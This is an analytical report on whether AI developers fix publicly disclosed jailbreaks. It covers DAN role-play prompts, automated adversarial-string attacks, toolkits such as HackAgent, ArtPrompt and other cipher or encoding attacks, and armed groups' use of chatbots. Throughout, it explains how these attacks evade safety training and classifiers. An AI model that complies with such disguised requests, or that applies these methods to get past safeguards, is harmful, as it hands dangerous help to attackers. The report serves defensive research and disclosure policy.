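# Public release of jailbreak code, and whether AI developers fix the attacks that are disclosed

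## What is a jailbreak, and what would it mean to patch one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. People have been writing jailbreaks since ChatGPT launched in 2022, and many publish them as prompts on social media, research papers or repositories of working code. AI developers see the same material and change their systems in response. How much harm or good publication does depends heavily on those changes. They are usually called "patches", a software term that fits language models rather badly.

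### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model begins as a base model, which learns to predict text from an enormous body of internet writing but doesn't learn to refuse requests. Refusal comes from later training, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes. First, the developer trains the model on sample answers of the kind it wants. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Where the samples and comparisons favour a refusal, say to a request for a nerve agent recipe, the model learns to refuse requests of that sort. This process, called safety training, discourages certain answers but doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge behind them, so attackers may still be able to recover it.

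Developers also use safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. With this "safety margin", a classifier that is slightly wrong about a request still tends to block it, but some people with ordinary questions get refusals.

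Developers can also monitor for jailbreaks. Anthropic runs some classifiers during conversations and more powerful ones offline to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company also keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. A developer that spots abuse can ban the account. It can also check identities or cap the number of queries, two other measures on NIST's list.

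The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth". Each layer will sometimes fail, and developers hope that the layers do not all fail on the same request. However, NIST warns that a classifier can fail on the same requests as the model it monitors.

### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. People can still disagree about whether an attack counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

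Much of the disagreement is about how broadly a jailbreak works. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker needs a method that keeps working through the many exchanges a seriously harmful project takes. Davies explains this in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute.

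Studies define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the word to text that works when added to many different requests, even in unrelated domains. One of Anthropic's safeguards reports requires detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a single domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, required success on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. A jailbreak that drew full answers to 60% of biology questions would be universal by Anthropic's definition but would miss FAR.AI's threshold.

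An encoding jailbreak disguises a request in another form of text, such as ASCII art (letters drawn with keyboard characters), Base64 or a cipher. It can succeed because a model may be able to read such text although its safety training rarely included any. A developer can block the wording of one published prompt, with its particular cipher and instructions, without blocking the general method of writing requests in cipher.

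### Why a jailbreak is not a bug

In software, a patch is fairly well defined. A programmer corrects the lines of code that contain the bug, the vendor releases the correction under a new version number, and anyone can check that the old exploit fails against the new version. Some of the institutions that deal with software flaws now cover jailbreaks too. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a US clearing house for software vulnerabilities, published a numbered entry, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Numbering a jailbreak makes it easier to discuss but does not identify any code to correct.

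A model has no single faulty line of code that a developer could correct to fix a jailbreak, because its tendency to refuse is spread across a vast quantity of numbers that training adjusted together. CNAS describes the result as a boundary, estimated from examples, between requests that the model answers and requests that it refuses. Better examples improve the estimate, but no model generalises perfectly from them, so the boundary is always wrong in some places, and attackers look for those places. In a footnote, Anthropic compares jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities and concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to discover and patch.

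Version numbers don't show much about what a developer has changed either. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026, after a US government order had led Anthropic to take it offline for almost three weeks, it had a new classifier but the same name. An outsider who retries an old prompt and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the developer blocked that prompt, retrained a classifier, altered the model or flagged the outsider's account. These are very different repairs, but the refusal looks much the same in each case.

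### Four changes that go by the name of patch

The quickest patch is to block the exact wording. The developer adds the published prompt, or something close to it, to a filter that reads requests before they reach the model. The model doesn't have to be retrained, which is how Quanta Magazine explained in December 2025 why fixes seem to follow new jailbreaks so quickly. But other wordings can still get through. Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to do poorly if copied word for word, because providers block them, so they used the same methods to write new prompts. Their 67 building blocks, most of them drawn from public papers, code and forums, combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, too many for a list of forbidden strings to cover.

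A more ambitious patch is to train a classifier on the attack method. The developer gathers many wordings of the same attack and trains the classifier to recognise what they have in common. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own figures. It also increased false alarms on routine coding and debugging. Methods unlike the training examples may still get through, and attackers can target the classifier itself. The model is unchanged, so it responds to any request that gets past the classifier as it did before. The classifier may also deliberately not cover every user, since Anthropic gives some users access to models whose output certain classifiers do not restrict.

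A developer can instead retrain the model, adding examples of the jailbreak to safety training with refusal as the right answer. The model may then refuse requests that no classifier catches, including wordings that nobody has published yet. But the model learns what to refuse from examples, and retraining leaves gaps of its own. Some jailbreaks also depend on abilities that the developer wants to keep. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, published in July 2026, allows a higher rating if a jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Encoding jailbreaks seem like plausible examples, because a model that can decode Base64 for a programmer can also decode it for an attacker.

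The last option is to restrict access. The developer can ban accounts, require proof of identity, limit queries or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. The jailbreak still works for anyone who has access, and a banned user can try another account or another company's model. Bans are also hard to target accurately. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) notes that companies have to track a huge volume of activity worldwide and are wary of blocking legitimate customers.

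An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, and none of the four fixes reaches a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Filters, account bans and monitoring operate on the developer's servers, but the copy runs elsewhere. If the developer supplies a classifier with the files, the person running them can leave it out. A retrained model is a new file, and the old one still behaves as it did at release. Most people running an outdated browser would welcome an update, but somebody who keeps an old model because a jailbreak works on it would not. That person may not need the jailbreak for long, because anyone who has the files can modify them to remove the safety training. Davies reports real progress in protecting some hosted models, but far less where attackers can manipulate the model's files directly.

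### Repeated tries, and what a success is worth

To tell whether any of these changes worked, researchers usually compare attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which a jailbreak works. Which of the two a study counts matters a great deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count requests, and that many studies score a request as a success if any of numerous attempts works. In one comparison they examined, the first attack scored 89% and the second 31%, but the first had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second had one.

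Repeating an attack raises the chance that at least one try succeeds, even if the attack itself doesn't improve. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1-p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1-(1-p)^k. At p = 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten tries, 63% for a hundred, and 98% for 392.

If a patch cuts a jailbreak's success rate to 1% per attempt, a tester who tries it ten times will see only refusals about 90% of the time, and may well report that the jailbreak no longer works. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 refusals in a row. Even without a jailbreak, a model that refuses a request once may comply on another try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, 100 times each with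 no jailbreak. For half of the requests, a fairly strict automated judge counted at least one of the 100 answers as a success.

Real tries are not independent. An attacker learns from a failure and changes the prompt, so later tries may have better odds than the first. But repeating a blocked prompt won't help if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, and a monitored service may close the account before the attacker has made many tries. According to the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. Under the formula, that would mean roughly 7% per try, but the formula assumes independent tries, and sophisticated attackers adapt between them.

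Requests also differ in how often they succeed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the formula describes each harmful request well, but the average success rate over a set climbs much more slowly because a few requests almost never succeed. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per try. If every request had that 1% chance, a hundred tries would succeed on about 63% of them, but here they succeed on only about 43%, and no number of tries would succeed on more than half.

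A jailbreak that is counted as successful may also give an attacker nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under a check that only looked for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a stricter judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. When the researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Strict judging can also miss real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used automated checks that required an answer to be compliant, relevant and full of the harmful specifics, and these missed almost a quarter of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised.

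Even a relevant answer can be poor, since a model that has to decode a cipher while solving a hard problem may get the problem wrong. Developers can take less comfort in this than they used to. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on Claude models answering science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. If an encoding jailbreak that produced muddled chemistry from an older model still works on a newer one, the chemistry may now be sound.

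For any published jailbreak, we need evidence of whether the developer made a fix, how soon after disclosure it came, and whether it stops the method or only the published wording.

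## What attack code has been released, and who uses it afterwards?

The earliest widely shared jailbreaks were a few hundred words of ordinary English that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. Many were role-play prompts, which ask the model to play a character with no rules. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to Failure-First, a research programme on how AI systems fail, DAN first appeared on Reddit in December 2022, and users responded to each of OpenAI's fixes with another version, up to DAN 13.0.

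### Prompts on forums

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected all kinds of prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them. These came from 803 accounts, of which 632 had posted only one, so most of these users were probably hobbyists. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

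The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of text. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven forums and websites. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt prompts that work, while prompts that don't spread soon disappear. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it had asked others not to post it publicly, where developers might detect it.

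Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven largest families on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, asking every question five times. The average success rate on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 68.5%, and five prompts passed 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That average overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because the questions covered topics such as legal advice and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without a jailbreak. Questions about illegal activity are a better guide, and on those the prompts raised the average success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

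### What the "240 days" measured

According to the abstract, the earliest of the five strongest prompts "has persisted online for over 240 days". A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so we can't use this figure to work out when OpenAI fixed anything. Failure-First misreports it as 240 days "before being patched", and also counts all 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues' evidence about fixes comes from a separate test of three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the version of 6 November 2023. The large drop therefore came between mid-June and early November, roughly five to ten months after the earliest DAN prompt in the collection, dated 8 January. This is only a rough bound, because the researchers tested the versions that OpenAI offers to programmers, and the ChatGPT website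 may have had its own filters.

The November fix seems to have worked largely by recognising wording. The model refused even to add one and one if the sum came with a known jailbreak. It answered 10.3% of questions that came with a jailbreak, far below the 41.6% it answered when asked plainly, so an attacker would have done better without one. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that detected the prompts themselves. When they changed about one word in ten, the highest success rate of any prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Across all the prompts, the various rewordings raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, so the fix still had part of its effect on new versions. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time with no rewording, perhaps because few people had noticed them.

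### Code that writes new attacks

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, released a program that generates new jailbreak wordings automatically, whereas a forum post gives its readers only one. The program searches for a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes a model less likely to refuse the request it accompanies. The search uses a model's internal numbers, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, one of the group then tried the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked.

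With several strings tried on each of 388 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time against GPT-3.5, almost half the time against GPT-4, and only about 2% of the time against Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between Claude 2 and the GPT models, because they had found the strings mainly by using Vicuna, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to carry over better between related models.

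Developers had very little notice. Zou and colleagues wrote that they had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but did not say how long before. Metz (2023), who covered the release for The New York Times on Thursday 27 July, reported that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week", which means a few days before at most. That might be enough time to block some sample strings, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that the older custom in software security was an embargo of a few months.

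It isn't clear that the companies blocked even the sample strings in time. The Center for AI Safety, where two of the researchers worked, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that the companies had "taken preliminary measures". But Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT on the day of release, and it worked as described. This was a single informal test, but it shows that OpenAI had not fully blocked that string.

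Metz also reported that the researchers had held back some attack strings to limit misuse. This can't have achieved much, because the code for making more was public. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that people could create "as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time. Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working soon, but were much less sure that anyone could block the underlying method.

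### Archives and toolkits

Many academics who studied jailbreaks withheld the prompts they had tested, and some websites that collected prompts closed, so other researchers had trouble checking results. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built a public archive to address this, and shared its contents with leading AI companies before opening it. For each attack, the archive holds the prompts, the models' answers, whether each answer was judged a success, and details such as the number of queries. It began with four attacks, including strings from Zou and colleagues' method and a role-play prompt that had been the most popular on Jailbreak Chat, a website that had since gone offline.

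In tests by Chao and colleagues in 2024, the role-play prompt still worked on Vicuna but failed on all 100 harmful requests with OpenAI's models. They thought OpenAI had probably patched the prompt because it was so popular. However, it also failed on all 100 requests with Llama 2, so ordinary safety training may have been enough to stop it. After the archive's release, the success rate of Zou-style strings on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, and Chao and colleagues again thought this was probably due to patches. Both results are for fixed wordings. Another attack in the archive, which uses random search to adjust its text, succeeded on 78% of requests with GPT-4.

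Toolkits supply the attacks as working programs. By 2024 researchers could use HarmBench, which implements both attacks and defences, or another framework with 11 jailbreak methods. HackAgent is a current open-source toolkit from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The user chooses an attack and a target, and a second AI model writes the prompts. In adaptive attacks, this model reads the target's refusals and tries again. The toolkit scores the answers and logs every attempt.

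In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used HackAgent to run four families of published attack against recent Claude models, drawing on a set of 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Claude Fable 5. Attacks that revised their prompts in response to refusals succeeded much more often, and the strongest worked on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5, without a human expert.

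PAIR, one of the adaptive methods, dates from 2023 and was among the first four in JailbreakBench. In Franco's tests, it still succeeded in 7.7% of attempts on Opus 4.8. This may be partly because PAIR has no fixed text to block. An attacker model chosen by the user writes its prompts, so the same code can probably produce better attacks as better open-weight models become available.

### How one release feeds both sides

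An attacker can start by copying a newly published jailbreak. If the developer has blocked that wording, the attacker can reword it. Shen and colleagues typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original score on the patched version of GPT-3.5. The attacker can also combine the jailbreak with other published tricks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If the release includes code, a program can do the rewording and combining, so the attacker needs much less skill.

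Researchers also build on released attacks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) collected jailbreak prompts that had been posted online, studied how 92 people with different backgrounds wrote their own, and used the findings to build a program that generates jailbreak prompts automatically. Zou and colleagues' method has become a standard starting point. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes it as one of the most popular automated jailbreaks and presents a stronger version, which attackers can also use. Researchers need the old attack as a baseline because they can only show that a new one is better by testing both on the same model and requests, with the same judge.

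Developers can download the same material and run the published attacks on a new model before launch to see which requests get through. They can then retrain the model or a classifier on the successful prompts, rerun the attacks to check whether the fix worked, and test harmless requests to check whether it blocks too much. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests, each matched to the topic of a harmful one. Chao and colleagues hoped that developers would train on their archive, and within two months of its preliminary release they reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 team had used their materials. This is good evidence that a major developer paid attention, but it doesn't show whether Google fixed anything as a result.

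Sending the material to developers privately is a less certain way to get it used. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to four model developers and to FlowGPT, a website where many of the prompts appeared. By the time they submitted their paper, LMSYS was the only developer that had acknowledged the report, and FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

A model trained on an archive's published prompts may refuse them and still answer a new prompt that uses the same method, so testing it on the same archive can overstate its safety. Chao and colleagues caution that old strings give only a lower bound on how often attacks could succeed, and that a proper test needs attacks tailored to the defence. A release that includes code is therefore more useful to developers, because they can generate new attacks against each fix, but it is also more useful to attackers for the same reason.

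### Criminals and armed groups

The most detailed evidence that an armed group uses jailbreaks comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The movement's two rival factions, one of them affiliated with Islamic State, had both set up dedicated AI units. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that each unit had five to 20 people and that Islamic State had supplied its affiliate with laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting round the platforms' restrictions. The Decoder dates Islamic State's jailbreak training to 2023.

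ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that AI helped with attack planning, weapons repair and the design of explosive devices, "as users have successfully circumvented some safeguards". In an AFP interview published in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich stressed how organised this was, with dedicated units and training in how to use chatbots. Juelich wants developers to test their systems against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Such groups would be much harder to stop than someone who pastes in one old jailbreak prompt.

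These are former members' recollections, and interviews alone can't establish how accurate or useful the chatbots' answers were. Some harmful answers may not have required a jailbreak. One former member told Juelich about simply asking how to build a bomb and getting detailed instructions. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes members disguising dangerous requests as legitimate projects. That takes no special software, and a persistent user could easily think of it without help. None of this coverage traces the group's methods to released code. The trainers may have learned from public forums or research papers, but their former pupils might not know whether they did.

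There is less public evidence about ordinary criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, without saying which ones. Shen and colleagues, citing earlier research, noted that jailbreak prompts were increasingly appearing in underground services that exploit public language models. This is the closest link here between shared prompts and crime, because the sellers were using the same sort of material that circulated on forums, but it isn't evidence that they had copied any particular release.

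Some reported cases of AI misuse may not involve jailbreaks. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025 had written a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT. A chatbot might help with much of such a text without detecting its purpose. Counting every such case as jailbreak misuse would overstate the role of jailbreaks, and attributing them all to published code would be an even greater overstatement.

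Developers are better placed to trace an attack to its source, at least while they keep the conversations, because they could compare an offender's prompts with public archives. A long passage in common would be strong evidence that the offender had used released material. It would be much harder to identify someone who had read about the method and written a new prompt, or who had run released code to generate one.

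## Were the ASCII-art attack and other encoding attacks fixed?

On 19 February 2024, researchers at four American universities published *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a jailbreak that uses ASCII art, together with the code to run it. The jailbreak hides the most sensitive words of a harmful request in pictures made of keyboard characters and leaves the rest in ordinary English. It got answers with the highest possible harm rating for 52% of requests, on average across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and Llama 2.

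### ArtPrompt in 2024

When Jiang and colleagues made the same 50 requests without the jailbreak, only about 1% of answers got that rating. With the jailbreak, the rate ranged from 78% on GPT-3.5 to 20% on Llama 2, with GPT-4 at 32%. These figures come from a version of the attack that could use many styles of lettering. With only the best single style, the average was 36% rather than 52%, so part of the higher figure may reflect extra tries.

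Three general-purpose defences of the time didn't help much. A filter that rejects statistically odd text lowered the attack's average success rate from 52% to 50%, and splitting the text into different units before the model read it made no difference on average. Paraphrasing each request beforehand cut the average to 39%. Most of that improvement was on Claude 2, where the rate fell from 52% to 8%, while on GPT-4 it rose slightly.

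Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that malicious people could misuse their prompts, but said they would share the prompts and code in the hope of helping others test models. Their ethics statement doesn't mention warning the developers first. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers jailbreak AI chatbots with ASCII art* called the jailbreak "a simple and effective attack". Their paper appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a major conference on language technology.

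OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have announced a fix for ArtPrompt. They may have fixed it without announcing it, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2023 with the prompts that Shen and colleagues studied. But nobody seems to have published a test of the original ArtPrompt on successive versions of the commercial models, so most of the evidence about fixes comes from tests of later variants and other encodings.

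### Why a disguise gets past safety training

Models can read some kinds of text that their safety training doesn't cover. The usual explanation comes from a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, which *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) credits with the term "mismatched generalization". A base model learns to read Base64 and simple ciphers because the internet contains them, but the examples in safety training are mostly in ordinary language.

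The order of training may matter too. Developers train a model to respond to requests before they train it to refuse some of them. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, suggests that when a task is unfamiliar enough, the earlier training still affects the model but the later training doesn't. This is only a hypothesis, but one of Rivasseau's results fits it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 usually refused harmful requests in cipher, but its refusals were longer than normal and tended to include related information, as if its safety training had partly failed.

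The ASCII-art jailbreak worked on the models of early 2024 even though they could hardly read ASCII art. In a reading test by Jiang and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4, identified only 25% of single letters and digits and 3% of short strings. The jailbreak apparently worked because a model could infer the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. That gave it enough information to answer, but the word that would normally have triggered a refusal never appeared in a form that safety training covered.

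Classifiers can have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues tested two open-weight classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in various encodings. Neither classifier blocked more than 2% of the requests in genuine ciphers.

A classifier can miss a disguised harmful request for two reasons, which need different repairs. It may be unable to decode the text, in which case training it on more verdicts won't help. Or it may decode the text internally and still return "safe", which more training could correct. Zhang and colleagues looked for the second failure with a probe, a simple statistical test for harmful content in the classifier's internal numbers. For one disguise that alters text only at the character level, they found this failure in seven or eight requests out of a hundred. The probe gave no reliable reading for ciphers, so we don't know which repair those would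 need.

A developer could decode requests before the classifier reads them. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier system, DecipherGuard, repaired much of the damage this way. But the decoder has to work on ciphers that the developer hasn't seen. Even a cipher that only swaps the letters of the alphabet has 26! possible versions, or about 4 × 10^26, and Rivasseau points out that no developer could train a classifier on harmful requests in all of them. Rivasseau suggests training a classifier to detect any attempt to communicate in cipher, harmful or not. It would flag some innocent puzzles and programming questions, so Rivasseau recommends that developers treat a flag as minor and not ban the user.

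Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Fairoze and others that no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in every case. Fairoze and colleagues then built prompts that the model could decipher but the filter couldn't, and used them to defeat four commercial systems and 14 open-weight classifiers. This limit applies to the classifiers developers would most like to use, because they run classifiers on an enormous number of requests and want to keep the cost low.

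### Does a more capable model make encodings safer?

A model can't usefully answer a request written in a cipher it can't read. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, gave unsafe answers 73.4% of the time, while Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2 struggled to produce valid text. The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, also concluded that a cipher absent from a model's training data could not work as an attack.

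By 2026 that conclusion no longer held for stronger models. Rivasseau got harmful answers from several recent commercial models by using arbitrary ciphers that the models had to learn during the conversation. Smaller or older models from the same companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) didn't refuse, but their answers were vague or gibberish. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern among Claude models, where Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Across three models, success at decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with success at answering the encoded science question.

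Some reassuring results are hard to interpret because an encoding attack can fail simply because the model can't decode the request. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the open-weight models could decode ROT13, a version of the Caesar cipher, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. ROT13 would have scored close to zero as a jailbreak on all of them, regardless of their safety training. The researchers rightly excluded these cases. Two Qwen2.5 models that could read Base64 gave answers above a fairly low threshold of harmfulness to about a fifth of 150 requests.

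Greater model ability can also help defenders. When the models in Rivasseau's tests reasoned step by step, they first rewrote the disguised request in plain English. This put the request in the form that safety training covers best, and the disguise no longer stopped the models from refusing. The disguise could still get past a separate classifier that read only the encoded text.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that read ASCII art better are less vulnerable to attacks that use it. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 72%. The share of ArtPrompt answers with the highest harm rating then fell from 72% to 64%, but that is only four fewer answers out of 50 and could easily be chance. *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found the opposite tendency on Llama 3 8B. It compared eight ways of presenting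 ASCII art, and the ones the model read more accurately also produced more successful jailbreaks, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.81 on two measures of reading.

These findings may not conflict, because Jiang and colleagues changed the model, while Yang and colleagues changed how easy the disguised text was to read. But four requests in one experiment and eight data points in the other are thin evidence about language models in general. A more plausible general rule is that a model's improved ability to read disguised text helps the attacker unless the developer's safety training improves too.

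### Shown to be blocked: old templates on two Claude models

Franco's tests are the best evidence that a developer's models now resist known encodings. In these tests, disguising requests with fixed templates worked only 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Claude Fable 5. These totals combine six kinds of template. Two are clearly encodings (Base64 and character ciphers), while the others include role-play and requests for an encyclopaedia article.

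We can still work out an upper limit for each encoding. The total of 46,956 is six times the number of harmful requests (7,826), so each template presumably accounts for 7,826 attempts. If all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 had come from Base64, Base64's success rate would have been 1.0%. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives 0.2%. The true rates are probably lower, although Franco's judges reviewed only attempts that a first automated scorer had flagged, so they would not have seen any successes it missed.

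Franco reasonably concludes that safety training has largely fixed these well-documented weaknesses. The results show that two recent models resist these published wordings. But Franco did not run the templates on any older Claude model, so the results don't show when the resistance appeared or whether Anthropic added it in response to a particular disclosure. They also come from about one attempt per template on each request, and a persistent attacker would make more. Franco didn't test ASCII art.

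We also can't assume that the next model will resist the same templates. Franco later tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with two other families of attack, but not with the old encodings. The combined success rate of those two families was 8.2%, up from 2.7% on Fable 5 and higher than the 5.8% on the older Opus 4.8. The success rate of a one-shot method that reframes a request persuasively rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks in the second round, which may account for some of the increase. An increase that large is still a good reason to retest old encodings on each new release.

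Anthropic researchers have tested encodings against one of the company's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tried 25 harmful biology requests with each of their 28 jailbreaks on three Claude models. Anthropic's latest biology classifier blocked nearly every request for most of the jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of requests past the classifier, but they also reduced the model's performance on science questions by roughly a third.

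Anthropic already knew of all 28 jailbreaks, because they came from its bug bounty programme, from expert testers at the UK and US government institutes, or from published papers. So a classifier can stop most of the ciphers its developer knows about and still miss some. But the figures for those ciphers don't show how often an attacker would get a harmful answer, because the model could still refuse or garble a request that the classifier let through.

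### Shown to work in a new variant

ASCII-art attacks still worked in 2025. Yang and colleagues designed a version that first uses harmless text to find out which presentation a model reads best, then tries each harmful request only once. They tuned it on open-weight models, then tested three commercial models using the settings that suited Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 41% of 160 harmful requests with GPT-4o, 25% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% with DeepSeek-V3. All three models came out after ArtPrompt, so their developers could have used its code to train or test them before release.

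Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched in February 2025 and the journal accepted the paper on 5 October 2025, so at least the test of that model took place a year or more after ArtPrompt's release. The test shows that Anthropic had not stopped the general method by then. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic had blocked the original wording, because Yang and colleagues used their own variant on the commercial models.

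They did rerun the original ArtPrompt method on four small open-weight models, where its average success rate was 23%. The 2024 figure was 52%, but the two studies used different models and requests, so the drop isn't evidence of a patch. On Mistral 7B, ArtPrompt succeeded on 42.5% of requests and asking plainly succeeded on 45%, so the disguise didn't help. On Llama 3 8B, asking plainly worked 2% of the time, ArtPrompt 11% and the new variant 30%. The published results for the commercial models don't include success rates for plain requests, so some of DeepSeek-V3's 61% may come from requests it would have answered anyway.

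External filters weakened the new variant but did not stop it. With Microsoft's Azure Content Safety in front of the model, the attack's success rate fell from 41% to 25% on GPT-4o and from 25% to 10% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Paraphrasing, which was the best of the three defences against ArtPrompt in 2024, was unreliable against the new variant. On Llama 3 8B, it made the attack slightly more effective.

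Researchers have likewise moved from a few familiar ciphers to whole families of them. In January 2025, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* reported that one such family worked on all the leading commercial models, open and closed. The paper also proposed some defences and credited another group with publishing a similar attack in October 2024.

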